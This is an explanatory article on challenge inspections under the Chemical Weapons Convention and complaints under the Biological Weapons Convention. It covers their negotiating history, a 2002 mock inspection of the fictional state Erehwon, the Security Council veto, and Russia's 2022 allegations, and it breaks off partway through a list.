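# Challenge inspections and complaint procedures that states rarely or never use in weapons treaties

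## How weapons treaties deal with a suspected violation

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one member state of a weapons treaty demands of any site in another, whether or not the site has been declared. The best-known right to demand one is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The older Biological Weapons Convention, adopted in 1972, does not provide for inspections, but it gives a member that suspects another of cheating the right to complain to the United Nations Security Council. Governments have rarely used either right, even while openly accusing one another of poisoning people.

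Both rights are forms of triggered verification, meaning checking that starts only when someone invokes it over a suspected violation. Treaties need it because of the weakness of the other kind of checking, which runs on a schedule.

### What routine inspection misses

A routine inspection is a scheduled check of a site that a state has declared. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities each year (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons [OPCW], *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the convention. Its inspectors visit declared sites and compare what they find with the state's declaration.

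The declarations cover much less than the ban does. The convention bans every toxic chemical unless its holder wants it for one of a limited list of permitted purposes. *Current Challenges Posed by Chemical Weapons*, an online course from Nonproliferation eLearning, explains that nobody could carry out inspections against a rule that broad. The treaty therefore adds three "schedules", which list agents and their ingredients, and bases reporting and inspection on them. Modern factories can switch between products and make batches just under the reporting thresholds. Such a plant may be innocent, but inspectors working from declarations have no reason to go there.

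Even with better lists, a state secretly making nerve agent would leave the building off its declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme. By 2016, outsiders thought that the programme was gone and that OPCW inspectors had verified its elimination. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, later OPCW investigations showed that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

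More information about Syria's chemical weapons emerged after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but about a year after the change of government a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. These were places to visit, and based on the visits made in 2025, the official said Syria should perhaps have declared at least two sites. Inspectors and the new authorities have also found large quantities of lethal weapons that the old government never declared, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

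An inspectorate cannot afford to look everywhere. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an annual budget of €83 million for all its work, or roughly €430,000 for each of its 193 member states. Its inspectors therefore need someone to tell them where to go, usually a government with an intelligence service.

Governments do not always pass on what they know. In 2025 the United States formally determined that Sudan had used chemical weapons in its civil war and imposed sanctions. In November 2026 the head of the OPCW said her staff had still received no detailed information on the allegations, and she asked members to share their evidence, confidentially if they preferred (The National, *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks*, 2026). She could not have ordered a challenge inspection herself, because only a member state can request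 one.

### The two conventions and their bodies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. In July 2023, members finished destroying their declared stockpiles, so most of the remaining doubt concerns undeclared weapons.

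All member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) meet in its principal organ, the Conference of the States Parties. Between sessions, an Executive Council of 41 elected states governs the organisation and handles suspicions about compliance. The Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, which is made up of the OPCW's staff, including its inspectors. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, has held the post since July 2026. In November 2026 she announced that the Secretariat would pause operational activities in December because the OPCW had not received a quarter of the year's budget.

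The Council is a political body whose members may include a state under suspicion. Sudan's army-aligned authorities sat on the Council while it considered the allegations against them, until the African group put forward other countries in November 2026. Russia lost an election for a Council seat during its war in Ukraine, after its East European neighbours refused to endorse it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 and with 189 members, bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological agents for hostile purposes. It has no inspectorate and no binding system of verification. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), members exchange voluntary annual declarations about their civilian biological work and otherwise rely on good faith. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons through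 a separate mechanism, but a state can violate the convention for years by developing or storing agents without using them.

A member that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It must supply all possible evidence, and members have to cooperate if the Council opens an investigation. In *Biological weapon allegations*, a survey of the events of 2022 for SIPRI, Lentzos writes that the convention doesn't specify how the Council should investigate. Lentzos also reports that a UN disarmament official warned that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate the claims then before the Council.

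Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of a joint UN and OPCW team responsible for identifying who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, Russia's ally, and the team's work ended.

The two treaties have opposite defaults. A challenge inspection under the chemical convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. An investigation under the biological convention goes ahead only if nine of the Security Council's fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it, so an accused permanent member can block the case against itself. The right to request a challenge inspection is much stronger on paper, but it is the one of the two that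 no state has used.

### From a private question to the Security Council

The conventions let a government that suspects a violation start with milder steps than an inspection or a complaint. In increasing order of severity, it can ask a question privately, formally request clarification, call a consultative meeting, demand an inspection, or complain to the Security Council.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains most of the treaty's rules for dealing with a suspected violation. One member may ask another directly about anything that raises doubt about compliance. The second member must reply within ten days with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how the information does so. The two governments can keep these exchanges private, so outsiders cannot count them.

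A formal clarification request goes through the Executive Council, which forwards it to the questioned state within 24 hours. That state must answer within ten days, and the Council passes the answer back to the requesting state within another 24 hours. The main difference from a private question is that the Council must also inform all members of the request.

An unsatisfied state can ask again, and the Council may then have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available data. The next step is a special session of the Council. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days of the original request, the state may ask for a special session of the whole Conference.

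States do use the clarification procedure. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a joint request through the Council. Russia responded on 13 March, within the time limit, and France wrote again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The article requires a reply by a deadline but cannot ensure that the reply is useful. Earlier clarification requests to Russia, about the nerve-agent attacks on the former intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, brought no useful engagement, according to Nonproliferation eLearning.

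Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member can call a consultative meeting of the members to discuss a suspected violation. Members worked out the procedure in 1986 and 1991 and have held two such meetings, both inconclusive. Cuba requested the first in 1997, alleging that the United States had spread insects to attack its crops. Russia requested the second in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine.

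The next step is a demand for an inspection, which only the chemical convention allows. A member may request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, and the inspected state may not refuse to let the team in. The requesting state must provide the information behind its concern and must not make unfounded requests. The biological convention has no such step, so a state that is still unsatisfied after a consultative meeting can only go to the Security Council. In 2022, Russia went from a diplomatic note to a formal Article VI complaint in a little over four months.

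The steps are ordered by increasing severity, but a state can skip some of them. Article IX says that members "should, whenever possible" first try to settle a doubt by talking, though this does not limit their right to demand an inspection. A government with good evidence could demand one on the first day.

A state would have to request a challenge inspection formally, by presenting the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. Calling for inspectors in a speech does not start the process. In July 2026 the United States told the Council that Sudan should give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026). When Dallafior described the case four months later, she mentioned clarification requests from some members and her own offer to help Sudan with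 a national investigation.

States have rarely or never used the two most serious procedures. No state requested a challenge inspection between the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW Director-General's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). As of late November 2026, no request had been publicly reported in the disputes over Russia and Sudan either. States have lodged one complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, Russia's in October 2022, and the Security Council voted down the investigation Russia proposed.

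### Three meanings of "unused"

People who call these procedures unused may mean any of three things, and the differences affect what one can conclude.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The Director-General's note of 2025 reports no requests for an investigation of alleged use either, a related procedure under the chemical convention for establishing whether someone has used chemical weapons. The absence of requests does not show why states have made none. The threat of inspection may keep states honest, or states may cheat while their accusers find demanding an inspection too burdensome or too likely to fail.

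A state may also invoke a procedure without effect, as Russia did with Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention. Its complaint may have failed partly because the case was poorly supported. From the vote and the explanations states gave for it, Lentzos concludes that thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members thought Russia's allegations lacked evidence. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint, although a permanent member could also veto action on one that accused it or a close ally.

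In the third case, governments suspect a violation and want action, but they use another procedure. The 2025 note describes the OPCW's recent history this way. Over the previous decade, the Secretariat had run what it calls contingency operations in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, all concerning the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. The note adds that the drafters designed challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use for a different security and political environment.

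Other procedures have only partly replaced the challenge inspection. After the attacks on Skripal in Salisbury and on Navalny, Britain and Germany each asked for a technical assistance visit, which the OPCW makes at the request of the state being visited. Inspectors can confirm which poison was used, but they do not enter the accused state. They therefore cannot establish whether it has a laboratory that makes the poison, which is what a challenge inspection is meant to determine. No state has invoked the challenge inspection, and other procedures have taken over some of its functions, so it is unused in two of the three senses.

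## How a chemical weapons challenge inspection would run

The best guides to how a challenge inspection would run are the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets the timing of many steps to the hour, and the practice inspections that governments and experts have staged since the late 1980s. The rules resulted from a long argument over how much access governments would give to their own secret sites in order to gain access to other countries' sites.

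### From "anywhere, any time" to negotiated access

In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then US vice president, presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that negotiated the ban on chemical weapons. He demanded inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal", though he later changed his mind (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The draft itself was somewhat narrower. According to a U.S. Army account, it referred to unimpeded access to places controlled by the inspected state's government, but the slogan became attached to it.

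The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, but the negotiators built their working text on it. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister told the conference that his government accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Western governments now had to take seriously the prospect of foreign inspectors at their most sensitive sites.

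Britain held practice inspections at its own sites to learn what a challenge inspection would involve. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the version under discussion drew largely on a British proposal of 1986 (Hansard, *Disarmament Policy*). In June 1989 he presented a paper in Geneva on trial inspections at military facilities (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990 the Ministry of Defence had finished a two-year programme of six practice inspections at government sites. A defence minister said the programme tested whether Britain could demonstrate its compliance and still protect legitimate national security interests (Hansard, 1990). Britain gave the other negotiators the results in a 25-page paper, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

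Other trials followed. Canada and the Netherlands reported on a joint one to the Conference on Disarmament in January 1991. CBW Events' catalogue *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a paper that Britain submitted that June on practice inspections at civil chemical plants. All these exercises dealt with the problem that the convention's drafters addressed through managed access, meaning negotiated limits on what inspectors see. John Walker of the British Foreign Office later told an expert workshop that, in Britain's experience, a host could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, as long as it prepared the site carefully (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

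By August 1991 the United States was arguing for less intrusive inspections than Bush, now president, had demanded in 1984. The Los Angeles Times reported that France and Canada led the opposition to the change, with support from most developed countries, while China and most developing countries wanted even looser rules. Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, complained that the United States was giving up the chance to see sites in the Third World. British ministers had also become more cautious. When a member of Parliament asked in July 1991 whether Britain still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal", Douglas Hogg, answering for the government, said only that "intrusive" challenge inspections would be essential (Hansard, 1991).

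The conference agreed on a final draft in August 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times article *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992). *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, says the last stage went quickly partly because the United States retreated on inspections.

The negotiators also rejected a milder "ad hoc" inspection, which Britain had proposed in 1989. Any member could have requested one without alleging a breach, and inspectors would only have checked whether a site's activities fell under the treaty's bans or its declaration rules. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, writes in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that developing countries thought this too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors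 in their factories. The convention therefore has no inspection between a routine visit to a declared plant and one that starts from an accusation.

The final text kept Bush's demand for inspections "anywhere" and, formally, his demand that states have no right to refuse them. It replaced his third demand, for inspections at "any time", with a timetable that gives the inspected state several days to prepare.

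### The request

The workshop where Walker spoke took place in Washington in May 2002. Twenty-eight experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary challenge inspection of a large site, because earlier trials had used teams of only about ten inspectors. Thomas Cataldo of the US Defense Department wrote the scenario.

In the scenario, the United States suspected the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, a complex of about 50 buildings that Erehwon had never declared. An American paediatrician had met a worker who told her that a plant there was making "gas warfare agents". US intelligence had intercepted a telephone call in which two managers argued about a shortage of ingredients, including one used in nerve agent, for a defence ministry order. Infrared images showed unusual activity at night.

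A government in this position can begin by asking the Director-General privately whether the OPCW could act at once. Its formal request then has to meet the rules in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, as set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The request must include:

- the state to be inspected and the point of entry, usually an airport;
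- the size and type of the site;
- the provisions that the state may have broken, the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion;
- the name of the observer whom the requesting state wants to send.

The list does not include the site's location, which the requesting state can withhold until shortly before the Director-General has to notify the inspected state. This preserves some surprise. When the requesting state names the site, it should supply a diagram, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible, and draw a boundary at least ten metres outside any building.

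The convention sets no standard of proof for a request. Tucker reports that the workshop's participants thought a request could fall far short of conclusive evidence and need not reveal its sources. But a vague request makes the inspectors' work harder, because they have only a few days on a 700-acre site and need to know which buildings matter. The requesting state can give them more detail in confidence through its observer. In the scenario, the inspectors' written mandate cited a report by a US citizen and some photographs but left out the intercepted call.

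The site may lie outside the accused state's borders. A member must accept an inspection anywhere under its "jurisdiction or control", and control extends to military bases abroad and occupied territory, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Asada points out in Thakur and Haru that Cuba could therefore demand an inspection of the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, on Cuban soil. A member's base in a country that has not joined the convention is harder to inspect, because the host has not agreed to admit inspectors. The member must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, but if it fails, it need only show that it took those measures.

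### The vote to stop it

The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention, according to the article reproduced in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

The requesting and inspected states cannot vote, but blocking the inspection still takes 31 votes, so their exclusion makes it harder to block. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote to block it. The inspection would go ahead if nine of those members voted against blocking it, abstained or were absent.

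The Council votes only on whether to stop the inspection, which Asada calls a "red light" procedure. He therefore expects the debate to centre on whether the request is abusive rather than whether the evidence is good enough. The 12-hour deadline also helps the requesting state. As of 2002, many Council delegates worked from Brussels, not The Hague, and would have struggled to assemble and get instructions from their capitals in time. The workshop's participants considered a successful block extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

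In the scenario, a US diplomat handed the request to the Director-General at 7:45 a.m. on Monday 1 July. The Council met at 1 p.m. but lacked the votes to stop the inspection, so preparations continued. By then, all its members had received the request. Participants in the real workshop assumed that an accused state would learn of a request almost immediately, either as a Council member itself or from another member. This is a good reason to leave the location out of the initial request.

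### Five days between notice and entry

The Director-General must tell the inspected state the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. Erehwon's government was told the location at 4 a.m. on Tuesday 2 July. An advance team of four landed at 5 p.m., 40 minutes late, with the American observer. The other 26 inspectors followed the next day with six tonnes of equipment, because the OPCW has no aircraft of its own and the commercial flights were nearly full.

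Once the team arrives, the two sides negotiate the perimeter, the line that marks the edge of the site. The inspected state can accept the line in the request or propose another within 24 hours. Its alternative must enclose the whole requested area and should normally run close to the original line. The state might want a larger perimeter to keep inspectors further from a sensitive building while they wait outside. It might also want more places to hide things and more ground for inspectors to search. The workshop's participants worried about this "needle in the haystack" problem.

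If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter after 24 hours, the host must take the inspection team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country. They can keep negotiating there for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's alternative perimeter becomes final. The host must also let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival, the sum of those two limits.

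Erehwon proposed a larger perimeter on the morning of 3 July. The OPCW asked only that the line move from the western to the eastern bank of a river. Erehwon did not agree until 9 p.m., 28 hours after the advance team had landed and four hours past the treaty's limit for that stage. Until then it refused to let the advance team leave the airport, saying that the rest of the team had to arrive first and that its officials had to examine the equipment. The inspectors then travelled five hours by bus and reached the area at 2 a.m. on 4 July. Erehwon housed them at a boy scout camp, where some had to share bunks.

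A briefing on the site and its safety rules ended at 5 a.m., with the perimeter settled and the inspectors ready. Erehwon's representative then told them they could enter in three days, at 5 a.m. on Sunday 7 July, exactly 108 hours after the advance team had landed.

| Step | Limit in Part X | Workshop scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | 13 hours before |
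| Team arrives in the country | Start of the clock | 5 p.m., 2 July |
| Team reaches the site | Within 36 hours of arrival | After 33 hours |
| Inspectors enter the site | Within 108 hours of arrival | After 108 hours |
| Inspection ends | Up to 84 hours after entry | 5 p.m., 10 July |

Erehwon had 121 hours between the notice and the opening of the gates. The treaty requires at least 12 hours' notice and allows up to 108 more hours before entry, so an inspected state that uses all its time gets at least 120 hours, or five days. Asada treats 120 hours as roughly the maximum, but the total can be longer because the notice can exceed 12 hours, for example if a flight connection is slow.

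Whether a state may use all 108 hours without a specific reason is open to dispute. Part X requires access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit, and Erehwon had nothing left to negotiate. But according to Tucker, the US Defense Department considered the period an absolute right, a view that was controversial. A host may have legitimate uses for the time, such as finding out who owns the buildings, getting a good map and securing unrelated secrets.

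The wait is much shorter at sites that a state has declared. Inspectors must reach the perimeter of a declared chemical plant within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and only a briefing of at most three hours may then delay them. The longest delay therefore applies to undeclared sites, which routine inspectors never visit.

Asada cites Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, who argued that chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up. Modern equipment could find traces of an agent in the vessel that had held it, even after extensive scrubbing. On this view, a five-day delay does little harm as long as inspectors eventually reach the right vessel. It does more harm when the evidence is easy to move, such as filled shells, laboratory notebooks or a small batch of finished agent.

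### Watching the gates

The convention guards against the removal of material from the site through exit monitoring, which means recording and sometimes searching the traffic that leaves. The inspected state must start this within 12 hours of the team's arrival, by keeping traffic logs or by photographing or filming every vehicle that leaves. Since the state may have learned the location 12 hours before the team landed, a day or more can pass with no record of what has left.

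From this point until the inspectors reach the perimeter, the only record may be the host's own. Tucker reports that the OPCW regarded this self-monitoring as "utterly lacking in credibility". The host could let a few inspectors go to the gates early, but it is not required to. The inspectors' arrival at the perimeter can be up to 36 hours after they land, and so 48 hours or more after the host learned the location. In Erehwon, they were in the area after 46 hours.

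Even then the inspectors cannot search everything. They may film all traffic and inspect departing vehicles, subject to negotiated limits. But Part X exempts people leaving on foot or in private passenger cars, as well as everyone and everything entering the site. An employee could therefore take incriminating files home by car. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a change of shift and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors stopped trying to check them all and concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

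Inspectors can still make some use of the waiting time. Once they reach the perimeter, they may work in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside, where they can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water, and point monitoring instruments inwards. Chemical production tends to leave traces in the surroundings, and Asada thinks these samples could be particularly useful.

### Inside the site

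The inspection may last up to 84 hours, including nights, unless the inspected state agrees to more. No national of the requesting or inspected state may serve on the team. Workshop participants expected inspectors to work eight-hour shifts, with another eight hours for reports and support work and eight for rest. Three or four small groups would stay behind to guard the gates and key buildings.

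Under managed access, the inspected state must provide the greatest degree of access it can, but it may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists the permitted measures. The host may remove papers from offices, shroud displays and equipment, and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose some buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for substances on the treaty's schedules or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

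In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Erehwon took full advantage of these rules. On the second day the inspectors found that it had told all the workers to stay at home, supposedly to make the site easier to search. That left only the complex's manager to interview, and trouble finding keys delayed the inspectors' entry to several buildings. On the third day officials said that the research laboratory did confidential government work and that inspectors could enter only five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by number. All five were empty. On the way out the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area down a corridor and asked to see it. The officials refused because the random draw had not selected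 it.

Several participants thought this a poor use of random selection, because if a single room out of 15 held the evidence, five random picks would find it one time in three. Random selection works far better on a row of identical storage bunkers. If eight of 15 bunkers held weapons, five random picks would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. For the laboratory, these participants would have had the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open and then pick the five rooms they wanted to examine closely.

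Article IX gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Part X lets it take account of constitutional limits on searches. In the United States, the government needs a separate criminal warrant for each owner of a private site who objects. Asada notes that a state which cannot get a warrant in time would not breach the convention by failing to give full access, and that a reluctant state could use this to limit access. The convention forbids using the provision to hide a violation, but Asada doubts how effective that ban would be in practice. The US law that implements the convention also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Asada thinks using that power would break the treaty.

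### Samples, interviews and the clock

An inspection team can do very little chemical analysis on site. Tucker cites a 2002 OPCW estimate of two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples, and one or two waste water samples, for a total of seven at most at a complex like Chamberlain. Unpacking and calibrating the laboratory equipment alone takes four to six hours. To be sure of results before they leave, inspectors should take their samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which means within the first 36 hours, when they know least about the site.

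The OPCW also required "blinding" software, which withholds part of each result to protect commercial secrets. The software had five levels, and the two sides had to negotiate which to use. At the strictest level, the machine showed only whether the sample contained a chemical from Schedule 1, the list that includes the classic nerve agents. The chemist could not see which chemical the machine had found, how well it matched the reference, or whether the machine was working properly. The software did not report chemicals outside the schedules, so a new agent would go unnoticed unless the team sent the sample to an outside laboratory. The workshop suggested dropping the software and letting the host watch the analysis instead.

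On the last day in Erehwon, the inspectors asked to sample what looked like drums of chemical waste. The officials refused but offered waste water from the site's treatment plant instead, to be analysed with blinding software. The analysis found no Schedule 1 chemicals. But the plant also treated waste from nearby factories, so a clean sample from it would prove little about Chamberlain's drums.

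Documents and conversations may be more informative than chemical analysis. Inspectors can check whether production records, overtime sheets and purchase orders fit the official explanation of what a plant does. In 2002, however, the OPCW did not recruit specialists in examining computers, and it employed few interpreters who knew the technical vocabulary. In a practice inspection in Brazil, the team had Spanish speakers but nobody who spoke Portuguese, and understood about three quarters of what it heard.

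The British trials had produced advice on these points for both inspectors and hosts. Walker told inspectors to choose their targets early, follow paper trails and not let the use of equipment dominate the mission. He advised hosts never to guess at an answer, and to be open wherever they had no particular secret to protect, since this made them more credible in the places where they did. But when staff at a trial site seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led.

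Handling the observer from the requesting state takes similar care. The inspected state can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had instructions to collect intelligence. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

### The reports and the Council's verdict

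The team must send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the requesting state, the inspected state and the Council all receive it. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. It can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons, but the Secretariat decides. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection and goes to every member of the convention.

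Inspectors report facts and assess how much access and cooperation they received, but they do not rule on guilt. The assessment matters a good deal in a case like Erehwon's, where inspectors had entered every building, at least in part, and detected no Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. The chemical findings alone are negative, but the locked corridor and the drums make the result more ambiguous. Workshop participants thought this was the realistic outcome, since a guilty government would rather be embarrassed for obstructing inspectors than let them find filled munitions. They expected a successful inspection to find "a whiff of cordite" at best, not a smoking gun.

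The Council then reviews the report. Under Article IX it must "address any concerns" about whether a violation has occurred, whether the request fell within the scope of the convention, and whether the requesting state abused its right. The wording on violations is deliberately weak. According to Asada, the United States strongly opposed letting the Council or the full Conference determine whether a state had broken the treaty. He believes it feared that the public would take a failure to find evidence as proof of innocence. The Council can still take measures to restore compliance and make recommendations to the Conference.

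Both states may take part in the review, and the accused state can use it to accuse the requesting state of abuse. Erehwon sent its deputy foreign minister, who told the Council that the request had been frivolous and abusive because the inspectors had found nothing. He demanded that the United States pay Erehwon's expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages for the bad publicity. His conclusion did not follow, because an inspection based on a well-founded suspicion can still find nothing. The Council would need a two-thirds majority to agree with him. It would then have to consider whether the United States should bear any of the "financial implications" of the inspection, a phrase that the convention does not define.

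## The biological weapons complaint to the Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention deals with suspected violations in two short articles that set no deadlines, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a detailed timetable for challenge inspections, with some deadlines measured in hours.

### Two short articles

Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises over the convention. They can do this privately between two governments, through the United Nations, or at a formal consultative meeting of the members. A member can request such a meeting without satisfying any standard of proof. But the meeting reaches conclusions only by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused take part, so either can block a finding. In *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, published on his blog The Trench in November 2022, disarmament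 researcher Jean Pascal Zanders calls this a fundamental flaw. He considers replacing consensus with a large majority vote, but points out that the result would still be a collective opinion rather than a statement of fact.

Article VI lets any member that "finds" another in breach lodge a complaint with the Security Council. The complainant must therefore reach its own verdict before anyone has investigated. The treaty text, reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, does not specify what evidence a complaint should include or how strong it must be, and members have never agreed on either point. The complainant does not have to sit on the Council, show that the breach harmed it, or try Article V first.

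The article's second paragraph commits members to cooperate in any investigation that the Council "may initiate". The word "may" leaves the decision to the Council, which can debate a complaint and then drop it. The duty to cooperate is general, and the article does not specify how much access an accused state must give. In October 2022 Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that members had never worked out procedures for such an investigation.

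A successful complaint would normally go through two stages. The Council would first decide whether to investigate, probably through a commission of inquiry. It would then consider the commission's findings and decide how to respond. If it concluded that the breach threatened international peace, it could impose sanctions but would not have to.

### The veto and the duty to abstain

A complainant can get a hearing fairly easily, because adding an item to the Council's agenda is a procedural decision that needs nine votes and that no permanent member can veto. Lawyers generally treat the decision to open an investigation as substantive, however, so the veto applies. When governments negotiated the convention, there was a suggestion that the permanent members give up the veto over investigations of alleged breaches, but it was not adopted.

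The UN Charter may contain a partial remedy. Article 27(3), the source of the veto, also provides that in decisions under Chapter VI "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and its Article 34 lets the Council investigate them. If one state accuses another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention and the other denies it, the two are arguably in a dispute. Either state would then have to abstain if it sits on the Council, so an accused permanent member could not veto the investigation.

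The rule was a compromise among the UN's founders. The United States and Britain thought no state should judge its own case, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto intact. They agreed that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement measures, such as sanctions, under Chapter VII. Council members abstained under this rule about a dozen times between 1946 and 1960. Argentina did so in 1960, when the Council criticised Israel for abducting Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

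Since then Council members have almost entirely ignored the rule. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and only Norway remarked that Russia should have abstained. But governments still cite the rule, which makes it hard to argue that they have agreed to abandon it. Germany told the General Assembly in April 2023 that Russia's vetoes over Ukraine had violated the rule.

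The duty to abstain would be very difficult to apply against a permanent member's wishes. The International Court of Justice has said that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which of its members are parties. A permanent member can insist that this preliminary question is substantive and veto the determination, a manoeuvre known as the double veto. The legal scholar Zimmermann argues that the double veto cannot apply here because it would make the duty to abstain meaningless, but the Council has never tested his argument. An accused state could also claim that the Council faces a "situation" and not a dispute, or that it is acting under Chapter VII.

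Even if the rule worked fully, it would bind only the parties to the dispute, so another permanent member could still veto an investigation of its ally. If an investigation found a violation, an accused permanent member would regain its veto when the Council turned to sanctions. The rule would therefore help mainly when the complaint is strong, the accused is a permanent member, and no other permanent member is willing to protect it.

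### Sverdlovsk, the trilateral talks and Cuba

In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a link to a secret weapons programme and raised its suspicions with Moscow, but it did not lodge a complaint under Article VI. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation, so Washington had little to gain from a complaint.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Britain raised the Soviet biological weapons programme in three-way talks with Russia instead of using the convention's complaint procedure. The talks did not settle the matter, and Russia did not fully account for the programme or for the activities it had inherited, according to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

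The Council can investigate a weapons programme without an Article VI complaint if its permanent members allow it. In 1999 it set up a commission with a detailed mandate to inspect Iraq. Mexico's delegate recalled this precedent when the Council considered Russia's complaint in 2022, according to the meeting's verbatim record, *Threats to international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2022).

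Cuba's 1997 allegation was also against a permanent member, the United States, which it accused of spreading the insect *Thrips palmi*, a crop pest. The consultative meeting that August was inconclusive, and Lentzos notes that the only official papers available from it are a procedural report and a follow-up letter. These give outsiders little basis for judging Cuba's evidence. Cuba did not take its complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

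### Russia's allegations and the September meeting

Russia had complained for years about American funding of biological research in former Soviet states, and it escalated these complaints after invading Ukraine in February 2022. In March its ambassador told the Security Council that the US Defense Department was supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine. He said the laboratories were doing experiments to make plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases more dangerous. The UN's disarmament chief replied that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

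In June Russia sent the United States and Ukraine lists of questions. The American government replied that the list it received contained only assertions and mischaracterisations of documents, not real questions. Russia then requested the consultative meeting that took place in Geneva from 5 to 9 September.

Lentzos describes four issues that Russia raised there:

- a US patent that it claimed could have uses in biological warfare;
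- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine;
- a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- money that Ukraine received from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

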